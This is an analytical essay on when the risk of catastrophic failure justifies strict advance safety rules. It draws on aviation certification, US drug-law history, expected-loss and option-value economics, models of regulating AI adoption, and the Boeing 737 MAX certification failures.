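# When catastrophic failures justify stricter engineering regulation

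## The question and the terms it needs

Governments regulate the safety of many engineered products, including aircraft, medicines, elevators, boilers and bridges. The rules vary in strictness, and engineers, lawyers and economists have long disagreed about when strict ones are worth having. Much of the disagreement is about what to do when a design is nearly good enough.

Suppose an engineer has a design that works almost every time. She can release it now and fix the problems customers report, which gets a useful product to people sooner and teaches her things no laboratory would have. Or she can hold it back, perhaps for years, while her team looks for the rare conditions under which it fails. A regulator can leave that decision to her and make her pay for any harm, or forbid the sale until she produces evidence about the rare failures. Releasing early is fine for a phone game, but almost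 nobody thinks it is fine for an airliner. Many technologies fall somewhere in between, and for some of them nobody is yet sure where. Advanced AI is one of these. In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that it may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is very large and cannot be undone, such as many deaths or the loss of a system on which many others depend. A gas leak that blows up an apartment building is catastrophic because no refund or repair can restore what was there, whereas a refrigerator that stops cooling only spoils the milk. Some industries define the term more precisely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies a failure in an aircraft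 system as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. This threshold is lower than most people have in mind when they use the word.

The failure rate is the probability of failure per unit of use, such as per flight hour or per year. A car that fails to start on one cold morning in 200 has a failure rate of half a percent per cold start. In aviation, engineers divide the number of times they expect a given failure over the working lives of all airplanes of a type by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The FAA's guideline for a catastrophic failure is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If a type has 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 90 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of failures of that kind is 0.09, so the fleet will most likely never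 have one, whereas at one in a million the expected number is 90.

Rapid iteration means building, using, observing failures and correcting them in short cycles, as a cook does when seasoning a soup by tasting it. Exhaustive correctness is the aim of showing that a system behaves as required in every situation it can meet, including rare ones. For a traffic signal at a simple crossroads, an engineer can check every combination of lights to confirm that crossing streams of cars never both get green. But the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated aircraft systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because there would be too many tests to run. Exhaustive correctness remains an aim for these systems, but engineers have to approach it by means other than exhaustive testing.

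An advance rule is a legal requirement that someone must meet before a product goes into use, whether or not the product has done any harm. For example, a learner can't drive alone until she passes a driving test, even if she already drives well. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a driver who dents a parked car owes its owner the repair. A government can combine the two, as it does for driving.

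### What a safety regulation consists of

An advance rule about safety starts from a standard, a statement of what the product must do or must never do. One standard for the systems of a large airplane is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any combination of failures that would cause one must be extremely improbable.

The maker then has to produce evidence that the product meets the standard. In aviation, the maker must analyze what could fail and with what effect, and support the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes three ways to check whether something conforms: testing it, inspecting it, and auditing the organization behind it.

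Advance rules differ in who judges the evidence. An approval regime is an advance rule under which a public authority must agree before a product is released. The FAA's *How it Works* outlines one such regime, aircraft certification. The manufacturer completes the tests and certifies that the design meets the agreed requirements. The agency runs its own checks, inspects the prototypes, oversees flight tests and then issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Other advance rules let the company judge the evidence itself, an arrangement the NIST guide calls a supplier's declaration of conformity.

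The last step is monitoring after release, which is needed because evidence gathered beforehand is never complete and products change. Airlines and manufacturers have to report incidents, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this duty among the interlocking reasons for aviation's strong safety record. ISO, the international standards organization, uses much the same order in its draft standard 17067, which goes from "selection and determination" through "review, decision and attestation" to "surveillance".

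Each of these parts can be strict or slack independently of the others, and disputes over whether a rule is "strict" are often about only one of them. A demanding standard may achieve little if the people who judge the evidence also profit from the sale. Brundage and colleagues draw that lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they attribute partly to excessive self-certification by the manufacturer under commercial pressure.

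### Rules that followed disasters

American medicine in 1937 had almost none of this. That year the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that people had taken safely for some time as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* puts the death toll at 105, and many of the victims were children with sore throats.

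No law had required the company to test for toxicity. Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few simple animal experiments, or a look through the medical journals, would have revealed the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. Inspectors and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six caused all the deaths. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it.

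Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, then caused thousands of children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Congress unanimously passed amendments in 1962 that made manufacturers prove a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also ended a rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

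In the aviation case, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, killing all 128 people aboard the two planes. Both crews were flying under visual rules, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other, and controllers had no duty to keep them apart in that airspace. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* credits the collision with bringing about the Airways Modernization Act of 1957 and playing a major part in the 1958 creation of the agency that became the FAA. More people died in two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958 before President Eisenhower asked Congress to act quickly, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

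*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a "tragedy narrative" in which a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, the public demands action, and politicians supply it. Scholars of regulation have noticed this sequence so often that the paper calls it a commonplace. The narrative is a claim about where rules come from, and it can't settle whether the rules were any good.

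One problem is that a list of disasters that led to rules leaves out the disasters after which nobody legislated and the rules that came without a disaster. Brundage and colleagues report that industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some aviation certification compulsory, because they believed the airplane would not reach its full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

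A disaster may also have little to do with the contents of the law it pushes through. In three cases, public horror got existing proposals passed, but it was no test of whether they were well drafted. The drug bill that passed in 1938 was already before Congress when the elixir deaths occurred, and it was stalled there for five years in all, according to the FDA's history of the Act. When the airliners collided in 1956, a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, was already working on the plan that would recommend an independent aviation agency. *Air Law*, a legal note on the 1958 Act, remarks that it took "several major air tragedies" for Congress to see the need for immediate action. The amendments of 1962 grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had opened in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements were misleading them.

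Thalidomide is the oddest of the three cases. The older law had largely worked in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used it to refuse approval because the safety data were insufficient. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had given the drug to 1,200 physicians, and the FDA links 17 American births with deformities to it. The agency drafted some of the new provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide. But the best-known change required proof of effectiveness, and an effective sedative can still deform a child.

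Outcomes after a rule takes effect are also hard to interpret. The FAA's list of mid-air collisions continues well past 1958. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people, more than had died in the Grand Canyon collision. Traffic was growing, so the number of collisions is a poor guide to the rate per flight. The FAA says the threat has fallen significantly since then, and it credits controlled airspace above 18,000 feet and collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit. We can't tell how much of that improvement required a law without knowing what airlines would have done otherwise.

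Of these cases, the elixir gives defenders of strict rules the strongest support, because a cheap test would have caught the poison and no law required one. That is good evidence for requiring that test, but it doesn't show how much more a drug law should require, or what medicines people would go without as a result.

People now cite this pattern as a reason to act early. Brundage and colleagues, who want independent audits of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), hope for safety progress "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". Hassan Shahidi, head of the US non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, gave The Straits Times similar advice: "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture." This advice is sensible if the rules that would have followed the catastrophe are worth having. Showing that they are requires an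 argument that doesn't rely on the order of events.

### The argument for stricter rules

Spelled out, the case for putting a stricter advance rule on some technology has six premises:

1. The harm that a failure could do is large beside the cost of preventing it.
2. The disaster is foreseeable, in the sense that people could predict its kind, though not its date or exact course, from what they already know.
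3. Stricter engineering would prevent it.
4. Makers cannot learn the danger away cheaply by trial and correction.
5. The rule costs less than the harm it prevents.
6. Liability, insurance and self-policing by the industry would not do the job.

If all six hold, the argument concludes, the government should impose the rule.

Suppose a dam stands above a town, and a proposed rule would bar owners from filling a reservoir until a state engineer has approved the spillway, the channel that carries off floodwater. A defender of the rule claims that a burst dam would drown the town, while a wider spillway would add only modestly to construction costs (premise 1). Engineers know that dams can fail when water pours over the top, even if nobody can predict the year of the storm (2), and a wider spillway would carry the flood (3). Waiting for a failure to show that the rule was needed would mean losing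 the town (4). Reviewing every spillway, including the many that are already adequate, costs less than the floods it prevents (5). And possible lawsuits from survivors, higher insurance premiums or a code published by the owners' association would not be enough to make owners build wide spillways (6). Each of these factual claims could be false for a particular dam.

Premises 1 and 5 are easy to confuse, but a precaution can be cheap even when the law requiring it is expensive. Premise 1 compares the harm with the cost of the engineering, which here means concrete. Premise 5 covers all the effects of the rule, including inspectors, paperwork, delay, sound dams held up for a year, and dams that are never built because approval takes too long. The only harm it counts as prevented is harm that the rule itself prevents, which is none if the owner would have built the wide spillway anyway.

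Premises 3 and 4 concern alternative ways of removing the same fault. If engineers can rule out a fault by careful work before release, but can also find and fix it afterwards at small cost, then premise 3 holds, premise 4 fails, and delaying the release gains little.

The argument needs every premise, so its opponents can reject it for different reasons. A software developer may grant that strict engineering works but deny premise 4, replying that she can repair her faults overnight. An economist may accept everything about the danger but deny premise 5, because he thinks the approval process costs more than it saves. A lawyer with faith in the courts will dispute premise 6. Samuel Massengill, who owned the company that sold the elixir, disputed premise 2. He expressed regret for the deaths but insisted, in a statement that Ballentine quotes, that he and his chemists "not once could have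 foreseen the unlooked-for results".

Refuting a premise defeats this argument but doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because the rule might be justified on other grounds. One is fairness to outsiders, the people a technology can harm even though they never chose to use or test it, such as the residents below the dam.

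## Weighing a rare disaster against the cost of preventing it

Premise 1 is that the harm a failure could do is large compared with the cost of preventing it. A company can check this from its accounts when failures are frequent. When failures are rare, the company pays for prevention every year but the harm usually never occurs, so a fair comparison has to put a price on harm that probably won't happen.

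### The expected-loss rule

The usual method is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure by the harm it would do. A precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it removes.

Engineers might offer a chemical plant two designs for its control system. The simple one is small and cheap because it leaves some rare situations unhandled, and it fails catastrophically once in 10,000 years of use. The thorough one fails once in a million years. If a failure costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 million a year with the simple design and $10,000 with the thorough one, so the thorough design is worth at most an extra $990,000 a year. If it costs an extra $5 million a year, premise 1 is false for this plant, even though the disaster would be enormous.

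Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and that the simple design's true rate is 1 in 100 a year. The average rate becomes 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.00109 a year. Thoroughness is then worth about $10.9 million a year, more than twice its $5 million cost. About $10 million of that value comes from the possibility that the engineers' best estimate, still 1 in 10,000, is wrong, so doubt about the rate can matter more than the best estimate.

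The opposite possibility, that the engineers have overestimated the risk, changes the expected loss very little. A 10% chance that the simple design is a hundred times safer than they believe lowers its expected loss only from $1 million to $901,000.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for a precaution only if the precaution would work in the situation people are worried about. If something the engineers missed would wreck both designs equally, thoroughness has no benefit in that 10% of cases, and its value falls to about $891,000 a year. Anyone who defends a strict rule by appealing to unknown dangers therefore has to explain why the rule would help against them.

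Finding out the true failure rate may also cost less than guarding against a high one. If thoroughness costs $5 million a year, a study that established the rate beforehand would be worth up to $3.6 million a year, because nine times out of ten the owner would learn that the simple design is good enough. Watching the plant run is a poor substitute, since ten years without a failure would only lower the chance that the simple design isn't good enough from 10% to about 9%.

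### How aviation ties probability to severity

Aviation regulators apply a rough version of this rule. The FAA sorts failures in an airplane's systems by severity and sets a different maximum probability for each class. The limits are orders of magnitude, and failures that don't affect safety have none.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
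| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

From major failures upward, each class must be a hundred times rarer than the next less severe one. If a catastrophic failure is a hundred times as bad as a hazardous one, the limits for those two classes permit the same expected loss.

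The one-in-a-billion limit came from a rough calculation in the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority needed a standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, the authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That left one in 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was onerous, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982.

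This derivation doesn't compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. The limit also allows more disasters than it seems to. In the earlier example, the expected number of failures of one kind was 0.09 over the life of a fleet of 1,000 airplanes. If the type had 100 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine. The FAA cautions that the figures aren't goals for accident rates. It has kept them because airplanes designed using these figures, backup systems and engineering judgment have proved acceptably safe in service.

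In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that AI regulators should copy the method. They note that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American and Council of Europe frameworks state an acceptable risk as a number. Under their proposal, a public authority would set a maximum probability of failure, and testers would then check whether a system stays below it. This would at least make public the judgment about how much risk to accept. But the British authority could start from a familiar rate of airliner accidents, and nobody has a comparable rate for catastrophic AI failures.

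### Whether many deaths at once count for more

In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail together from one cause. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of losing power through a faulty controller. If the faults are independent, about one hospital loses power each year, and nearby hospitals take its patients. If one software flaw would shut off all 1,000 together, the average is still one hospital a year, but when the failure happens, no nearby hospital has the power to take patients. The expected-loss rule can account for this as long as the analyst enters the real harm of the joint failure, which is more than 1,000 times the harm of a single one.

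Ignoring correlation between failures can also make a disaster seem much rarer than it is. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of pump failures come from dirty fluid that stops both, the pair fails about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent.

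Irreversible losses can deserve extra weight because repair can't limit the harm. When people can repair a loss, the harm is roughly the cost of the repair plus whatever they suffer in the meantime. A loss that takes a large share of what a person or a country has also hurts more than many small losses that add up to the same sum, which is why homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire.

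Some people hold that a disaster killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths simply because the deaths happen together. Others object that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, and for the family, however many others die that day. Suppose a safety budget can prevent either ten separate deaths a year or a rare disaster that would kill an average of eight people a year. If officials choose to prevent the disaster because mass death seems worse, two more people die each year on average.

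Giving deaths extra weight because they happen together leads to more deaths overall. This objection doesn't apply to the other harms that follow when many people die at once, such as swamped hospitals or a town that can't recover, and an analyst should estimate those and add them in. Aviation's scale gives no extra weight to the number of deaths, since the same probability limit applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills 500.

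### When nobody knows the probability

So far the engineers have had some estimate of the probability, even if they doubted it. For a new technology they may have no good basis for one, and they know least about the worst outcomes.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about extreme events can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. An analyst with few data on such events has to estimate how widely outcomes spread as well as the typical outcome. Uncertainty about the spread puts extra probability on the extremes, and Weitzman found that further evidence doesn't remove this effect. The result is a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as disasters get larger.

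Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, and every disaster ten times larger is ten times less likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. A $10 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 adds another $10 million, and so does a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000. If there is no largest possible disaster, the expected loss grows without limit as larger disasters are included.

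Weitzman's own version, which he called the Dismal Theorem, measures people's welfare instead of dollars. It assumes that losses hurt more and more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. With a fat tail, the calculation then has no finite answer. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should pay almost anything to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. If either is missing, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can still give an answer. In the dollar example, the sum is finite if the damage has a ceiling. If the worst possible disaster costs $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, the expected loss is $60 million a year.

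I think Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending. A weaker form of Weitzman's worry still holds, though, because half of that $60 million comes from disasters of a trillion dollars or more, whose probabilities are mostly guesswork. An analyst who left those disasters out for lack of data would be assuming they can't happen.

Another response is to decide without relying on probabilities. Under the broad form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious threat without waiting for proof. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has criticized this form because acting and not acting both carry risks, so a government that followed it consistently could do neither. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, it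 can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, while still considering its cost.

Delay can also have a catastrophic worst case. Suppose a new kind of vaccine plant might leak a dangerous virus. Forbidding the plant removes that danger but leaves the country without enough vaccine if an epidemic comes first. Comparing worst cases doesn't settle the matter here, so regulators have to consider how likely each one is. Sunstein's narrower principle is most useful when one option risks catastrophe and the other involves only bearable losses. In a 2024 article in Business & Finance, the economist Joshua Gans made a milder point about AI. He wrote that a pause would delay the benefits, so the fears behind it should rest on more than speculation.

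### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that irreversibility can justify delaying a project even when the probabilities are known and the project looks worthwhile. An irreversible step removes the chance to decide later with better information, and a standard comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of that chance.

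Suppose a country could line its water pipes with a new material. The lining would save $10 million in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it leaches a poison that does $40 million of harm per period. Once the lining is in, nobody can take it out. Before the second period starts, laboratory tests will show whether it is poisonous.

If the country lines the pipes now, it expects to save $20 million and suffer $16 million of harm (20% of $80 million). The net gain is $4 million, so the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the country waits, it gains nothing in the first period and then lines the pipes only if the tests find no poison. That gives it an 80% chance of gaining $10 million, or $8 million on average, which is twice the expected gain from lining the pipes now.

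The advantage of waiting disappears if workers can remove the lining cheaply. Then the country can start at once, expect a gain of $2 million in the first period, and remove it if the news is bad. That plan is worth $10 million, more than waiting is worth.

### Learning with time or learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy, with AI as their main case. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, in which case some of the sectors using it can't switch back and suffer permanent damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

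An imagined planner who cares about everyone's welfare introduces the new technology in a sector once today's gain exceeds the expected loss. When the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the current probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes future gains and losses count for less. The bracket is the total loss over all future years for a sector that can't switch back.

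Acemoglu and Lensman worked an example with an initial disaster probability of 20%, an average wait of 20 years if the disaster is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The planner introduces the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and reaches all sectors in about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, or almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

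Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, both because the damage grows with its capabilities and because fast growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

The result also depends heavily on the gap between the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%, and the growth rate. The formula divides permanent damage by that gap, which multiplies a year's damage by about 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when growth is 3.8%. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are.

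They also found that companies which bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. Companies may even adopt it in the wrong order, if they bear the least damage from the uses that harm society most. One remedy the researchers propose is a rule, set in advance, that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the probability of disaster has fallen far enough.

All of this assumes that evidence about the danger accumulates over time at the same rate, however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead uses a two-period model in which a harm can be discovered only through use. The probability of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

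Suppose laboratory tests of the water pipes reveal nothing, and the poison shows up only in people who have drunk the water for one period. A country that waits then learns nothing during that period.

| Plan | Gain if laboratory tests reveal the poison | Gain if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Line every pipe now, permanently | $4 million | $4 million |
| Line every pipe now, removably | $10 million | $10 million |
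| Wait one period, then decide | $8 million | $2 million |

Waiting was the better plan for a permanent lining, but it is now the worse one. If the lining is removable, the country should start at once even with a 30% chance of poison. It expects to lose money in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than the loss, and this remains true until the chance of poison reaches 40%. In Gans's model, the country should still hold back somewhat if the lining is permanent. At the original 20% chance of poison, the best plan is to line about two-thirds of the pipes at first, which is worth roughly $4.7 million.

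The two models differ on whether people can learn of the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume they can. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they accept that early adoption might speed up learning. Gans accepts that laboratory evidence works well for building codes and for medicines and other physical products, because these products behave much the same outside the laboratory. He expects it to work less well when people change their behavior in response to the product, as students may when an AI system can write their essays. The answer can therefore differ between two faults of the same product, since a laboratory can find a toxic solvent in a medicine more easily than it can find out how patients will misuse it.

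Small trials are a middle option between waiting and full release, and their value depends on how much can be learned from a few users. If lining a tenth of the pipes is certain to reveal the poison, a trial of that size is worth $7.6 million, nearly as much as waiting for a good laboratory test. If the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, the trial is worth about $2.7 million, and the country would do better to line all the pipes.

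Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model this trade-off in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their model, a trial with more users is more likely to produce evidence, and is certain to do so once the number of users reaches a threshold, which may be a small group or the entire population. They conclude that a regulator should either permit release at once or require a trial on a limited group, then choose between wide release and withdrawal. A tax on expected harm works less well in their model because developers may be more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who can't observe developers' beliefs. Financial regulators already do something similar to these trials. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since followed.

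A small trial can still irreversibly harm the people in it, as the American distribution of thalidomide to doctors did. It can also miss harm that appears only after the trial ends. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for delayed harm by letting short-run effects differ from long-run ones, so that some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial. They also cite Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), who found that regulators that don't know how quickly firms learn do best by limiting the number of users and changing that limit over time.

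## What makes a disaster foreseeable

Engineers can design against a danger only after somebody has thought of it. Premise 2 is that people could predict the kind of disaster from what they already know.

### How specific a prediction has to be

Sometimes a person predicts a particular failure in writing. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers that a seal in the rocket joints could fail and kill the crew. Six months later a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

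More often nobody predicts the particular failure, but people who know the field would expect one like it. A sensor on the outside of an airplane can hit a bird, ice up or be badly repaired. Engineers can't say which sensor will fail on which flight, but they would expect some to fail in a fleet of thousands.

There are also failures that nobody could have described in advance. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases weren't flammable or poisonous. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work out until 1974 that these gases release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. A cautious chemist in 1930 might have worried about a gas that never seems to break down, but couldn't have named the harm or designed a test for it. Premise 2 therefore holds for the booster seal and the airplane sensor, but not for the refrigerant.

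Almost anything is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. "Something on this airplane will break" is true of every airplane and doesn't help anyone design one. A prediction supports a rule only if it is specific enough to suggest a precaution, as "this sensor may give false readings" suggests fitting a second one. By that standard, Samuel Massengill was wrong to call the 105 deaths from his elixir unforeseeable. His chemists needed to foresee only that an untested solvent might be poisonous, which was a reason to look up its toxicity. It is harder to classify accidents in which every part works as designed and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

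### Precaution without a known probability

American courts have a formula for deciding whether somebody should have guarded against a danger. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour for the government broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge empty. Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), made the answer depend on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the loss if it happens (L). A person who omits the precaution is negligent if

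B < P × L

This is the expected-loss rule, except that a court applies it after the accident. Hand conceded in a case two years later that the quantities are hard to measure.

Someone who doesn't know the probability of an accident (P) can still divide the cost of a precaution (B) by the harm the accident would do (L) to find how likely the accident must be for the precaution to be worthwhile. Suppose a second brake for a fairground ride costs $5,000 a year and would prevent a brake failure that would do $20 million of harm. The second brake is worth fitting if the ride would otherwise fail more often than once in 4,000 years. The owner only has to know whether the annual probability is above or below 1 in 4,000. If similar rides fail about once in 500 years, the second brake is worth fitting.

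If an owner has no idea of the danger, the formula also applies to the effort of finding out, so he should at least phone the manufacturer. Courts ask what a reasonable person in his position would have known, so an owner who never asked can't use ignorance as a defense. But the formula doesn't require anyone to guard against a danger that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

It is least helpful when informed people disagree so widely about P that some of their estimates justify the precaution and others don't. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX and the space shuttle.

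### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's, and their size and position made the airplane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

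Boeing counted on pilots to respond if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, wrongly pushed the nose down. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a flight simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten, and he described the result as catastrophic. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The committee found the test mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about it.

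Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in time allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore didn't apply. Had Boeing assumed that some crews would respond too late, the classification would have been "catastrophic" and one sensor would not have been enough. The NTSB added that the simulator tests behind the classification reproduced the movement of the tail but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

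Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. The FAA authorizes some of them to judge on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. At least four of these authorized employees knew of the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any reported it. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 an authorized employee raised a concern about faulty readings and repeated activation, which Boeing's test pilots discounted. Neither the question nor the concern went outside the company. In a company survey that year, 39% of the authorized employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

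Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX, and Southwest had ordered 200. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing's program managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later the FAA, which didn't know about the redesign, agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing didn't repeat its failure analysis for the new version. The transportation department's inspector general later found that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

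That crash came on October 29, 2018, when a false reading set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the airplane hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The airplane had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew survived because a third pilot, riding in the spare seat, told them to cut the power to the tail's motor. Their captain didn't mention this remedy in the maintenance log.

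### The decision to keep flying

The FAA issued a directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, and it completed an analysis of the remaining risk on December 3, FlightGlobal reported. The analysis predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 airplanes if MCAS was not fixed. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the airplane keep flying until then. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later told Congress that the agency had thought the directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America.

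Whether to ground the fleet depended on the risk of another crash in the seven months before the fix. If the risk is the same for every airplane and every year, the FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes comes to one per 9,600 years of an airplane's service. About 400 airplanes flying for seven months would then have had a little over a 2% chance of another crash. With 190 deaths per crash, valued at $10 million each, the expected loss is about $46 million, or $16,500 per airplane per month. Airlines pay many times that to lease an airliner, so on the FAA's own figures, the Hand formula didn't require a grounding.

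In those figures, the FAA assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault in service. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two flights are very little evidence, but if the FAA's assumption was right, the chance of even one failure in two flights was only about 2%.

| Share of crews who fail to react properly | Expected crashes before the fix | Expected loss per airplane per month |
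|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.02 | $16,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.24 | $165,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2 | $825,000 |

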